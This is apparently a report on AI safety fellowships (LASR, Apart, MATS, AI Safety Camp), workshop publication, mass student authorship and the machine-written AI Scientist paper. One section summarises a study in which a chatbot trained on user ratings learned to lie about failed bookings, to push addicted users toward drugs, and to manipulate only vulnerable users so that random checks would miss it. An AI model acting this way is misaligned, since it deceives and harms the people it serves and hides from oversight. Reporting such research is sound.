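LASR Labs puts participants in teams of three or four, each with an experienced supervisor, to work full-time in a shared London office for 13 weeks. In the first week, "week 0", participants study and criticise a handful of possible projects, then say which they would like to join. The teams have the other 12 weeks to write a paper and submit it as a preprint, workshop paper or conference paper. For the programme that starts in January 2027, it offers each participant £15,000 for living expenses, plus food, office space and flights.

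A team with twelve weeks for a machine-learning project needs a question it can answer with existing models and mostly existing code. By the end, it usually has one effect or method tested in a narrow setting, which fits in a workshop paper of four or five pages. Main-conference reviewers would probably ask for more models, comparisons with other methods and some evidence that the effect matters in other settings.

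Participants also need a result quickly. LASR recruits people who want a safety job within a year, and promises them a published result as evidence that they can do research. A main-conference decision at NeurIPS takes about twenty weeks, which is longer than the whole programme, while a workshop decision usually takes a month.

Workshop deadlines are also more flexible. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each have one main-conference deadline a year, but each hosts dozens of workshops that can set different dates. ResponsibleFM, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, was still accepting papers on 3 November.

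Even so, the programme's dates don't always fit the workshop deadlines. LASR's summer 2026 cohort started on 20 July, and NeurIPS suggested 29 August as the deadline for workshop papers, when the teams had done five of their twelve weeks of research. They could submit very early work, look for a workshop with a later deadline, or wait for the ICLR workshops in February. The timing is better for the next cohort, which finishes on 9 April. That leaves about four weeks to submit if the NeurIPS main conference and the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop keep their 2026 deadlines.

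### LASR's record

| Cohort | Result according to LASR |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 (as AI Safety Hub Labs) | Four of five groups had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR |
| Summer 2024 | All five papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops |
| Spring 2025 | Half of the papers accepted at NeurIPS |
| Later cohorts | No acceptance rate given |

These figures come from recruitment posts, and LASR Labs has changed what it counts. In its post for summer 2025, it counted groups for 2023 and papers for 2024. A year later, it gave the share of one cohort's papers accepted at NeurIPS. The newest post lists three papers at the NeurIPS 2025 main conference and a best paper award at an ICML 2025 workshop, but not how many papers the teams wrote. Recruiting organisations tend to choose their best numbers. LASR does not seem to have published acceptance figures for its 2026 cohorts.

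LASR's five acceptances out of five are less impressive than they sound, because competent papers should achieve roughly that result. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepted 65% of submissions in 2024. If each LASR paper had a 65% chance at each of two workshops, it would get into at least one with probability 1 − 0.35², or about 88%, and all five papers would get in about half the time. The real chances are unknown, and LASR does not say how many workshops each team tried.

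The spring 2025 result is stronger, because the main conference accepted only 24.5% of papers that year, but the cohort was probably tiny. LASR mentions an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2025 in the same sentence as the spring 2025 figure, but the oral seems to have been *A is for Absorption*, which LASR lists among its summer 2024 papers. If so, only two of the three main-conference papers are left for spring 2025, and they would be half of a four-paper cohort. Four papers of average quality would produce at least two acceptances about a quarter of the time.

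*A is for Absorption* (Chanin and colleagues, 2024) shows the programme's value better than the percentages do. It studied sparse autoencoders, the tools for splitting a model's activations into readable features that Karvonen and colleagues tested on board games. The team checked whether a feature that seems to mean "this word starts with S" is active on every word that starts with S. First letters make a good test because anyone can look up the right answer for the whole vocabulary. The feature stayed off for some words that start with S. For example, it might not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" signalled the first letter instead.

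The reason is simple. Let s be the direction that stands for "starts with S" and w the direction for everything else about "short". An autoencoder can represent the word in two ways:

s + w, using two active features, or (s + w), using a single feature that points in the combined direction

A single feature for "short" can give the same vector as the S feature combined with another feature. Training penalises active features, so it favours the single feature, and the S feature does not activate on "short". Someone who relied on the S feature to find every word starting with S would miss this one without any warning. The same failure would be more worrying with a feature for deception.

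The preprint of September 2024 measured how often absorption occurs in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma models, and found more of it in wider and sparser autoencoders. The workshop abstract linked the problem to promoting sparsity when features occur together, and suggested that changing an autoencoder's size or sparsity would not be enough to solve it. Another NeurIPS 2024 listing limited the study to "Spelling Tasks" in its title. In the abstract for the NeurIPS 2025 oral, the team states more firmly that optimising for sparsity causes absorption, and treats it as a general problem for features that form a hierarchy, such as algebra and geometry under maths. The oral came more than a year after the preprint, long after the 13 weeks had ended.

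### Apart Research: from a weekend to a paper

Apart Research lets people try research before they give up a job or move to another city. A team writes a short report during a weekend hackathon. Apart invites the most promising participants to its Studio, where they turn the idea into a research proposal, and then takes some of them into a remote fellowship to write the paper. Apart Research gave these totals in November 2025:

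| Stage | Length | People and output | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hackathon | 48 hours | Over 5,000 participants, 485 reports | About $12,500 per event |
| Studio | 4 to 6 weeks | 45 participants since December 2024 | About $1,000 per person |
| Fellowship | 4 to 6 months | 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed publications | About $5,000 per person |

The table does not follow one group of people from row to row, because Apart only introduced the Studio in late 2024 and earlier fellows skipped it. Several fellows may also share a paper, and recent fellows may not have finished. Still, even if all 22 publications started at a hackathon, fewer than one in twenty of the 485 reports has led to a peer-reviewed paper so far.

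An early hackathon on failures in systems with several AI agents did somewhat better. It drew 21 reports, and Apart Research says it led to two NeurIPS workshop papers and two contributions to a large review of multi-agent risks. By early 2024, when Apart gave this account, ten of the 24 fellows from 2023 had completed their research.

Apart reported one paper at the NeurIPS 2025 main conference (it says a second was rejected for lack of space) and four at the workshops, including a spotlight at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. It also says that many recent Studio proposals went straight into NeurIPS workshops. A proposal takes at most six weeks after the hackathon, so some workshops evidently accept work that a small team can do in under two months. Apart's work can also go well beyond workshop level. Its best-known paper, DarkBench, which presents a test for manipulative design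 in chatbots, was an oral at ICLR 2025.

Apart's method is also cheap. At $5,000 each, 105 fellows would have cost about $525,000, or $24,000 per publication, excluding the hackathons. A LASR team of three or four now receives between £45,000 and £60,000 in living expenses alone. However, LASR's participants work full-time, and nearly every team with a known result has had a paper accepted somewhere. Apart drops most people on purpose, and argues that those who leave early still take away a finished report.

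### MATS: ten weeks and then four months

MATS has the longest publication list of the four, but its main programme may be too short to produce many papers. MATS reviewed the four-month extension that followed its winter 2023–24 programme and found that almost all the scholars (as it then called its fellows) had stayed because, after ten weeks, they had just built up momentum and were far from having strong results to publish. Many said that the extension was often the only time they produced work that outsiders could judge.

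About 75% of the extension scholars published something, counting blog posts and code. The share with a peer-reviewed paper is unclear. MATS writes in its summary that 57% of those who published had a paper accepted at a conference, but later writes that 57% of the entire cohort had a peer-reviewed paper. The summary is probably right, because the follow-up had only 18 respondents and no whole number out of 18 rounds to 57%. Eight out of 14 does, and 14 out of 18 is fairly close to 75%. That would mean 8 of the 18 respondents, or around 44%, had an accepted paper.

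Blog posts have been at least as important. MATS surveyed 72 alumni from the four earlier programmes and found that 68% had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post. When asked about their publications, 78% said these "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but this figure doesn't separate those who thought it merely possible from those who thought it likely. Only 8% thought MATS had much improved their quality.

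MATS's publication and citation totals have grown quickly. When recruiting for its summer 2026 programme, MATS advertised more than 150 papers by 446 fellows, with 7,400 citations. By the time it was recruiting for autumn, it had 527 alumni and more than 200 publications. Its latest figures are 215 publications, 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59, meaning that at least 59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each.

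None of these totals separates workshops from main conferences, and they mix quite different contributions by fellows. MATS's summer 2024 page lists RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which METR compared AI agents with human experts. One of its 23 authors is credited as a MATS scholar. The page also lists *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, by two scholars and their mentor, Neel Nanda. The two papers had 53 and 48 citations, so they count almost equally in MATS's total, though only the second gives much evidence of what fellows can do.

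### A study of manipulation

MATS also mentions a summer 2024 study of language models trained on user feedback, which appeared at NeurIPS workshops and then at the ICLR 2025 main conference. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues examined what happens when a company trains a chatbot to get as many thumbs-up ratings as possible. Users who enjoy being flattered or misled may give the worst answers the highest ratings.

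The researchers had a language model chat with simulated users rather than real people, while another model predicted how each user would rate the conversation. They trained the chatbot towards the conversations with the best ratings and away from those with the worst, then repeated the process. In one setting, the chatbot had to book travel through a system that sometimes failed, and it learned to tell users that failed bookings had worked. In another, it encouraged users with an addiction to take the drug they were trying to avoid.

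In the most troubling result, only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, and the chatbot learned to recognise them and treat everyone else properly. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. The team also tried adding ordinary safety training and using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation became subtler.

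The central experiment stayed the same between versions, but the presentation became more careful. The preprint was titled *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The ICLR version is titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which no longer states the result. Its abstract limits the findings to the settings studied and describes them as a case study, while the preprint's abstract described them as a cautionary tale. The change is sensible because the study used simulated users.

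It is hard to credit the workshops with this. ICLR's deadline was in early October 2024, so the authors had submitted the full paper more than two months before they could discuss it at NeurIPS. Workshop comments may have influenced the final wording, but so may ICLR's reviews. The workshops' only certain benefit, as with the self-other overlap paper, was an early audience.

### The coin at the end of the level

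AI Safety Camp does not require a paper, and its output is very different from LASR's. The camp's list of projects from its first nine editions has 84 entries, with 58 classified as blog posts, 15 as papers (one of them listed twice) and 11 as software. Some entries are only drafts or promises of a later post. One paper from the camp gave alignment research one of its standard terms.

Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau and James Le, with Lee Sharkey, joined AI Safety Camp's fifth edition in 2021 to study what they called objective robustness failures. They were looking for a trained agent that keeps all its skills in unfamiliar conditions but uses them for the wrong purpose. Researchers already knew that agents can fail in such conditions, but they usually had in mind an agent that stops doing anything sensible, like a robot that falls over on a new kind of floor.

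Their clearest example uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin after training, the agent still dodged the obstacles expertly but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it.

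The team published two forum posts, one on the experiments and one on terminology, and Rohin Shah summarised them in the *Alignment Newsletter*. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, also covered the results. An ICML 2021 workshop on uncertainty and robustness accepted the work as a poster. The camp's list still has a reminder to add a NeurIPS link if the paper appears there, which suggests that the team also submitted it to NeurIPS that year without success. ICML accepted the paper for its main conference in 2022, with a short talk.

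Three things had changed by then. The name was now *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which is easier to understand and caught on. Langosco had become first author and David Krueger, who later co-organised SoLaR, had joined as senior author. The paper also had a formal definition of the problem, which answers an obvious objection: how can anyone tell whether an agent has the wrong goal or is just behaving badly? The authors compare two explanations of its actions. One treats it as an agent pursuing some goal, and the other as a device that reacts to inputs without one. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when

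reward in the new conditions is low, and P(actions | agent) > P(actions | device)

An agent that heads efficiently for the wrong place meets the second condition, while one that moves at random does not. The definition gives reviewers something more exact than a description of a misguided video game character, but it doesn't settle every case because it depends on which goals and devices one allows.

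The workshop accepted the original demonstration on its own merits, and the experiments in that version are most of what people remember. The main conference version, roughly a year later, added a better name, a definition and an experienced co-author.

### Do the deadlines choose the research?

One objection is that a fellowship that needs a paper in three months has a reason to avoid questions that take longer. Even a well-meaning supervisor who has seen one team finish with nothing will suggest something safer to the next. Over several cohorts, the field would get more benchmarks and small experiments on open models, but less theory and fewer careful replications and projects that might fail.

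MATS's own extension report provides some of the best evidence that conference deadlines shape fellowship research. It says that the deadlines for NeurIPS (22 May 2024) and the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (29 May) were important milestones that influenced what scholars focused on. Its suggested improvements include fitting "the program and project scopes" to conference deadlines. A deadline gets a project finished, but choosing the project's scope to fit the deadline also rules out some research questions.

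The subjects of MATS projects also fit the objection, though less clearly. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that 52% of the cohort's final presentations involved interpretability. Interpretability has free tools, small models and, since 2024, its own workshop. But the cohort also had several interpretability mentors, including Nanda, who had ten scholars, and mentors largely decide what their scholars work on. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues thought the share was too high and planned to reduce it.

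LASR tells applicants that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in importance, and it gives participants week 0 to compare projects before they commit. This addresses careless choice, but it does less about the deadline problem, since every project on offer has presumably already been chosen to fit into 12 weeks. MATS chooses mentors first, partly by how much their research might reduce catastrophic risk, and tries to keep a varied portfolio in case some approaches fail. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an analysis of MATS admissions, calls publication a "narrow outcome" that misses other kinds of impact.

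Apart's reply is the frankest. In its 2024 funding application, it listed poor research taste, both its own and its participants', as a way the whole project could fail. Its remedies are outside advisers, discussions with mentors and peer review. Peer review is an odd remedy, because if reviewers favour small, tidy results, it will reward the choice that critics worry about.

AI Safety Camp offers a more convincing answer to the problem of short deadlines, though perhaps by accident. A team at its first edition, in early 2018, started work on reinforcement learning in Newcomblike environments, where the outcome depends on other parties' predictions of what the agent will do. The paper came out in December 2020, and NeurIPS gave it a spotlight in 2021. No programme could have demanded that result in three months, but the camp brought the team together and they kept working after it ended.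 The goal misgeneralisation and absorption papers also took far longer than the programmes they came from, which suggests that how much a short deadline harms research depends heavily on whether anybody funds the following year.

Submitting also benefits fellows, which weighs against the objection. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% of MATS scholars still considered their publication record an obstacle to an alignment career. One respondent to the alumni survey wrote that the skills and workshop paper from MATS "led directly" to a job. The deadline helps people who have never finished a research project, and strangers reviewing the paper can catch mistakes that a friendly mentor has stopped noticing.

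Workshop contacts benefit fellows less than they benefit researchers working alone, because fellows can already meet collaborators and present their work through their programme. In the alumni survey, 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS. MATS's *Summer 2025* describes a closing symposium with ten spotlight talks and a poster session for all 98 fellows' projects. A paper also did not guarantee a job. Five months after the 2024 extension, three of the 18 respondents to MATS's survey were unemployed, and MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company's safety team and had done so.

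On balance, requiring a paper seems good for a first project but bad as a permanent way to choose research. The easiest improvement would be to let teams submit a negative result, a replication or an account of why the idea did not work, and to count it as a full success in the next recruitment post. LASR already accepts preprints as an outcome but doesn't highlight them in its posts.

### Good fellows or good fellowships?

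The acceptance figures also don't show how much the programmes contribute. MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants for winter 2023–24, and individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33%. Of the accepted applicants who took the coding test, 40% had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. The introduction to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, describes some tangible research output as practically a requirement for admission. People who have already produced research are likely to produce more of it, with or without a fellowship.

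After that programme, mentors judged that 77% of the 56 scholars they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference. Rocket and colleagues list this under the programme's impact, but the mentors had chosen most of these scholars because they expected roughly this level of ability. Apart selects even more openly, admitting people to each stage based on their work in the previous one. LASR uses a skills test and an interview, and has taken both undergraduates and engineers with ten years at Google.

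Double-blind review, which SoLaR uses, limits the effect of a mentor's reputation, because reviewers don't see the names unless they have come across the preprint. A mentor's judgement can still help, since someone who has published in a field for years knows which question is ready to be studied, which comparison a reviewer will ask for and when to stop. The manipulation study's team included Carroll, then finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, and Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who also led safety work at Google DeepMind. The study's acceptance at ICLR is good evidence of its quality but weaker evidence of what the newcomers on the team could do by themselves. The goal misgeneralisation poster is better evidence of that, because the camp team got it into a workshop before Krueger joined.

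Shared authorship adds to the difficulty. A LASR paper goes on three or four CVs, and its acceptance means a few reviewers found the joint result sound enough and relevant to their workshop. A supervisor can explain in a reference who had the idea and who fixed the code, which is one reason to read the reference alongside the paper.

Alumni surveys won't separate the effects of selection from those of training either. Fewer than half of the eligible alumni answered the 2024 survey, and the 123 respondents to a later MATS survey were heavily skewed towards successful people, according to an analysis of it. The obvious comparison is between fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place. MATS had such a group in winter 2023–24, when it was short of money and considered the applicants just below the cutoff quite talented. If a few dozen of them had published nearly as much as the fellows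 two years later, selection would account for most of the fellows' publication record.

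## Mass student authorship and a machine-written paper

Fellowships such as MATS choose their participants carefully, so their fellows' acceptances are weak evidence of how selective workshops are. Two cases from outside alignment fellowships are more informative. Algoverse, a company that charges high-school and college students for research mentoring, got dozens of papers into workshops in a single year. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, submitted three papers written entirely by AI, and one passed review.

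### Sixty papers "accepted to NeurIPS 2025"

On 27 October 2025, Algoverse (2025) announced that NeurIPS had accepted 60 "unique papers" by 230 of its students, up from 7 papers the year before. It called NeurIPS the most prestigious conference in the field and wrote that publications there "represent groundbreaking contributions". The word "workshop" appears once in the announcement, in a heading halfway down the list of papers.

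All the papers seem to be workshop papers. Algoverse sorted them under 24 headings, such as Mechanistic Interpretability and LLM Evaluation, which look like the names or abbreviations of workshops. None is for the main conference. The list has 63 entries but only 54 different titles, because nine papers appear twice, each accepted by two workshops. Some headings look garbled, which would make the acceptances under them harder to verify. The seven papers under "Entity Reasoning", for example, are mostly about making models reason more efficiently, so they were presumably at a workshop on efficient reasoning.

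Algoverse used to state more clearly that its papers were accepted to workshops. In October 2024, it announced that six teams had papers accepted to "various NeurIPS 2024 Workshops" (Algoverse, 2024). In March 2025, its headline was "Algoverse ICLR 2025 Acceptances", though the first entry named a workshop, Building Trust in LLMs. By October 2025, neither the headline nor the text identified the papers as workshop papers.

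Omitting that these were workshop papers changes the claim a great deal. The NeurIPS main conference accepted about 5,300 papers in 2025, so 60 would have been more than 1% of the total, a very surprising result for students on a part-time course. Sixty workshop papers are much less surprising. The workshop on evaluating language models, where Algoverse lists seven papers, seems to have accepted 188 of 244 submissions (77%).

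The acceptance rate for Algoverse papers also suggests that they do about as well as the average workshop submission, or slightly worse. Borderless' *Algoverse AI Research Program*, a listing for prospective students, gives a rate of 68–73%, which is normal for a workshop. The teams evidently submit some papers more than once, so their rate per submission is probably lower.

That is respectable given the time involved. According to Borderless, students work in teams of three or four for 5 to 10 hours a week over 12 weeks. A team of four therefore works at most 480 hours in total, about as much as one full-time LASR participant. Some workshops evidently accept work that a small team of beginners can do in its spare time with a mentor.

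A machine-learning researcher who reads "accepted to NeurIPS" on a student's CV will ask which track, but a parent or university admissions officer probably won't. Those readers matter here because Algoverse follows its figures by mentioning that the previous year's authors went on to Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. "Accepted to workshops at NeurIPS 2025" would have been accurate, and still impressive for a seventeen-year-old.

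### One name on 113 papers

In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported on Algoverse's founder, Kevin Zhu, who had recently finished a bachelor's degree in computer science at Berkeley. Landymore summarises the report for the website Futurism in *AI "Research" Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say*. Zhu claimed 113 papers that year, 89 of them at NeurIPS that week. Algoverse students, who each pay $3,325 for the course, co-authored many of the papers.

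Hany Farid, a computer science professor at Berkeley, called the papers a "disaster" and said Zhu could not have contributed meaningfully to so many. He suspected the work was "vibe coding", meaning people had let AI tools write the software without much checking. Zhu would not confirm or deny that AI had written the papers, but said the teams sometimes used language models for copy-editing and clarity. NextShark's *AI research boom draws scrutiny after single author claims 113 papers* reports that the subjects ranged from finding nomadic herders in sub-Saharan Africa to assessing skin lesions and translating Indonesian dialects, and that Zhu advertised "100+ top conference papers" on LinkedIn.

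Landymore also blurs the distinction between workshops and the main conference by blaming people like Zhu for the growth in NeurIPS submissions since 2020. The totals cited in the article include only main conference submissions, but most or all of Zhu's 89 papers were presumably at workshops.

Zhu later replied in an online discussion of AI safety programmes that the fee pays for mentoring, advice and computing, much as tuition pays for a master's degree. He added that Algoverse gives financial aid to students who have no realistic way into a university lab. Algoverse also runs a separate AI safety fellowship, which is free and philanthropically funded. Zhu called the *Guardian*'s narrative misleading, saying that Algoverse's papers are a "rounding error" in the field's growth and had to meet the same standard as everyone else's. He said he would be happy to see workshops raise that standard.

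The "rounding error" defence holds for machine learning as a whole but not for individual workshops. One reader replied that Zhu co-authored 10 of the 223 papers at one NeurIPS 2025 workshop, or about 4.5%. Algoverse lists eight papers at that year's Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which received 320 submissions.

Zhu is right that the papers passed the same review as others, but this doesn't answer Farid's main complaint, which is about authorship. Reviewers usually see one anonymous paper at a time, so they can't tell that the same person's name is on dozens of others, and nobody asks them to judge who did the work.

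But Farid's "disaster" seems too harsh on the students. Four of the 54 papers earned a spotlight or a talk, and two of the spotlights were at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, whose organisers know the subject well. One of these two is about emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Zhu also says that a large fraction of the paid programme's research is related to AI safety. The titles support this, since about a third concern subjects such as jailbreaks, deception and sycophancy (a model telling users what they want to hear).

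Algoverse's business model is a bigger worry than any one paper. LASR pays people to do research and has some reason to care about its quality, since funders and employers will read it. A student who pays Algoverse $3,325 mostly wants an acceptance in time for applications, and Algoverse can provide that by finding one of the many workshops with high acceptance rates.

### Three papers by the AI Scientist

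Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Oxford built the AI Scientist to do a whole machine-learning project by itself. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which links several existing language models.

A person gives the system a topic. It proposes ideas and searches the literature to check whether they are new. It experiments in four stages: a minimal prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove or change parts of a method to see which ones matter. In each stage it writes several programs in parallel. It marks a program as buggy if the code crashes or if a model that can read images finds problems in the graphs. It tries to repair some of the buggy programs and improve the best of the others, and a language model chooses one to start the next stage. Finally, the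 system writes the paper and revises it to fit the page limit.

The team tested the system on I Can't Believe It's Not Better, an ICLR 2025 workshop for negative and unexpected results in deep learning. They had permission from ICLR's leadership, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board. The workshop had 43 submissions, including three from the AI Scientist. Reviewers knew that some papers might be machine-written but not which, and they could decline to review them. The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any of its papers that were accepted, because researchers had not yet settled whether machine-written papers belong in the scientific record.

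People selected the papers but did not edit them. The system produced about forty ideas in two batches, and the team picked three. They ran the full process several times on each idea and submitted the best manuscript for each. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out. They were testing whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, and they leave the question of how often it can do so for later.

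One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored too low to be accepted. Because of the agreed withdrawal, the organisers did not carry out the meta-review, the last step before acceptance. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could in theory still have rejected the paper, though they later told the team they would very likely have accepted it.

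### What the reviewers missed

The successful paper is about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A network that has learned to add and multiply small numbers should, for instance, cope with a sum it has never seen. The AI Scientist tried to encourage this by changing what the network minimises in training:

training loss = error on the task + λ × change in the representation from one symbol to the next

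The number λ sets how strongly training discourages abrupt changes. Discouraging them did not make the network any better at unfamiliar arithmetic and sometimes made it learn less well. At most venues that would have counted against the paper, but this workshop had asked for negative results, and the reviewers praised the clear account of the failure.

Yamada and colleagues then read the paper and its code more closely than the reviewers had, and found that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set. This is a serious flaw in a study of generalisation, because a network can answer the overlapping questions from memory, leaving less than half the test to show whether the method helped with new sums. The paper also misdescribed one of its graphs, made a claim that another graph contradicted, and credited the LSTM, a well-known type of network, to a 2016 textbook instead of its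 inventors.

The description of the method was also misleading. A reader could easily think that the penalty applied to the network's hidden states (its running memory of what it has read), but the code applied it to the input embeddings (the vectors that stand for each symbol). The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 made this mistake and summarised the method as a penalty on the hidden state. Another reviewer, who gave it a 6, chose a confidence rating meaning that they quite likely "did not understand central parts of the paper".

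These reviewers were not necessarily careless. The overlap was visible only in the code, and nobody expects a volunteer to run the code behind a four-page paper. But a workshop acceptance evidently does not mean anyone has checked whether the experiment measured what the paper says it did.

More thorough review is unreliable in a different way, because committees can disagree about the same paper. In 2021 NeurIPS had two committees assess some of the same main-conference submissions. According to figures in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which uses the results as a benchmark for human reviewers, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted.

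### How impressive was one in three?

Lu and colleagues published their account of the experiment in *Nature* in March 2026. They report that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at that year's ICLR main conference. The team had also reviewed all three papers themselves and judged one good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

If three papers each have a 70% chance of acceptance, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets in and a 78% chance that at least two do. One out of three is therefore slightly poor, especially for papers that people had picked as the best of a larger batch. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* that a mediocre graduate student could do as well.

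The cost is the more important number. Jeff Clune, one of the senior researchers, told Scientific American that the system produced a passable paper in 15 hours for about $140. Schneider thought a graduate student might need a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper. (The $140 presumably leaves out the runs that the team threw away, but even twenty of those would cost less than Algoverse charges one student.)

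The group Autoscience also reported that ICLR workshops had accepted papers by its system before they accepted the AI Scientist's. Sakana AI describes what seems to be the same work as partly machine-written papers in the 2025 Tiny Papers track. People had written the related-work section and polished the language, and the track accepted the papers even though the reviewers on average recommended rejection. Another company, Intology, announced that its system had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, after people had checked the results and handled correspondence with reviewers.

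By the following year, producing such a paper no longer took a research team. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel (2026) writes that coding agents can "readily churn out workshop-quality papers with minimal human intervention". Raffel gave an agent a few papers and a generic outline of how research works, and it produced a plausible submission in a few hours on a machine with graphics processors.

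Because of this, an employer can no longer treat a workshop paper alone as good evidence that somebody spent months learning to run experiments and write them up. For a newcomer, that evidence was most of the paper's value. A workshop paper was never strong evidence that a result was right.

### The rules for 2026 and 2027

For its 2026 workshops, ICLR banned AI-generated papers from the tiny and short tracks. Araujo and colleagues justify the ban by calling these tracks "a participatory initiative". A machine-written paper takes up a place there without bringing a newcomer into the field. Authors may use AI as an aid, but the paper must be primarily human work, with original thought and analysis. The AI Scientist wrote its papers to a four-page limit, so they would probably be banned from these tracks today.

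ICLR leaves decisions about longer workshop papers to the organisers, who can even admit AI systems as primary authors or reviewers. Araujo and colleagues ask organisers who do so to explain this in their proposal, and suggest that they state which systems they permit, what the AI will do, and how people will check its work. ICLR can reject a proposal that ignores its requirements or cancel a workshop it has already accepted. But the AI for Peace workshop at ICLR 2026 states in its call for papers that AI-generated papers "are not allowed", and at least one NeurIPS 2026 workshop refuses both AI-written submissions and AI-generated reviews.

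Enforcing any of this is difficult. If a student thinks of an experiment, has an agent write and run the code, checks the results and rewrites the agent's draft, reasonable people could disagree about whether the paper is primarily human work. Readers may not be able to tell from the finished text how it was produced. Yanan Sui, senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that conferences and journals usually lack reliable ways to detect AI-generated work.

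ICLR promises to give its 2027 workshops tools that flag AI-generated papers, reviews and meta-reviews, but it does not specify in its call what organisers should do with a flagged paper. If the tools resemble the detector that the interpretability workshop's chairs tried at ICML 2026, they will assess writing style rather than identify who did the research, so organisers would be wise to treat a flag as a reason to read the paper carefully.

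The main conference has stricter rules. ICLR 2027 required each submission to include a section, not counted towards the page limit, on how its authors used AI. Nobody may be an author on more than 20 submissions or submit more than one paper on which no author is qualified to review. To qualify, an author needs an accepted paper at one of about two dozen listed conferences and journals.

*Submission policies for ICLR 2027* gives the chairs' reasons. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee, and about 40% of those came from people who had submitted several such papers. ICLR rejected a quarter of them before review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers that had an author on the committee, although the chairs add that many were excellent. The chairs also find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to even 20 papers. Fewer than 0.2%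 of authors had submitted more than 20, and none of them had more than 20 accepted.

Zhu's 89 papers would have far exceeded that limit, but the quotas apply only to the main conference. ICLR has announced no limit for its workshops, where bulk submission is easier and, judging by Algoverse's evidence, more successful.

### A first-time author with nobody to vouch for them

The ban on machine-written short papers should help honest beginners. A short-paper track for people without resources would be of little use to them if anyone could fill it with machine-written papers at $140 each. The ban gives organisers a clear reason to reject such papers, and beginners can still use AI for code and for correcting their English.

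The detection tools are riskier. At the ICML 2026 interpretability workshop, single-author papers had more AI-flagged text than average, so an organiser may be suspicious when an unknown person submits alone. A first-time author whose paper is wrongly flagged has no earlier publications to point to, as a professor would. It would be sensible for a beginner to keep dated notes, early drafts and the code's full history, and to state plainly what the AI did even if the workshop does not ask. They should also be able to explain every experiment from memory, which is harder to fake than a clean detector score.

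ICLR's one-paper quota restricts newcomers working alone more than those with published mentors. Workshop papers do not seem to help an author qualify as a reviewer, because the list consists of conferences and journals and ICLR treats workshops as venues without proceedings. A student whom Algoverse described as "accepted to NeurIPS" would therefore still count as a new author at ICLR. A MATS fellow can usually avoid the limit by writing with a mentor who has published at one of the listed venues. Someone working alone has to find a qualified co-author, and the chairs acknowledge that the rule gives established researchers an incentive to offer their names on work they did not do.

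Most people working alone on a first project have only one paper to submit, so the quota doesn't limit them directly. They are more likely to notice its effect at the workshops, where papers over the quota may be submitted instead. ICLR 2027 will announce its decisions on 9 December, and the suggested workshop deadline is 1 February. That gives newcomers and everyone they are competing with nearly eight weeks to turn a rejected paper into a workshop submission.

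## Safety venues with other rules: SafeAI, ILIAD and the Alignment Workshop

Most workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accept submissions from anyone, have volunteers review them in a few weeks and publish no proceedings. Three other safety venues work differently. SafeAI published its papers in proceedings, ILIAD offers to pay its reviewers and publishes some of their opinions, and FAR.AI's Alignment Workshop selects people instead of papers.

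### SafeAI, 2019 to 2023

SafeAI was a workshop at AAAI, a large annual conference that covers all of artificial intelligence. It first met in Honolulu in January 2019, a few months before Safe ML. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which co-organised it, wrote in *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) that the workshops were meant to embed safety in the wider field and give researchers somewhere to publish good safety work.

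The papers appeared in CEUR Workshop Proceedings, a free online series for computer science workshops. SafeAI's *Submissions* describes the series as archival only in the sense that papers cannot be removed once published. Authors kept their copyright and could leave their paper out of the proceedings, which presumably mattered to those who hoped to submit the work to a main conference later and wanted to avoid a dispute over whether it was already published.

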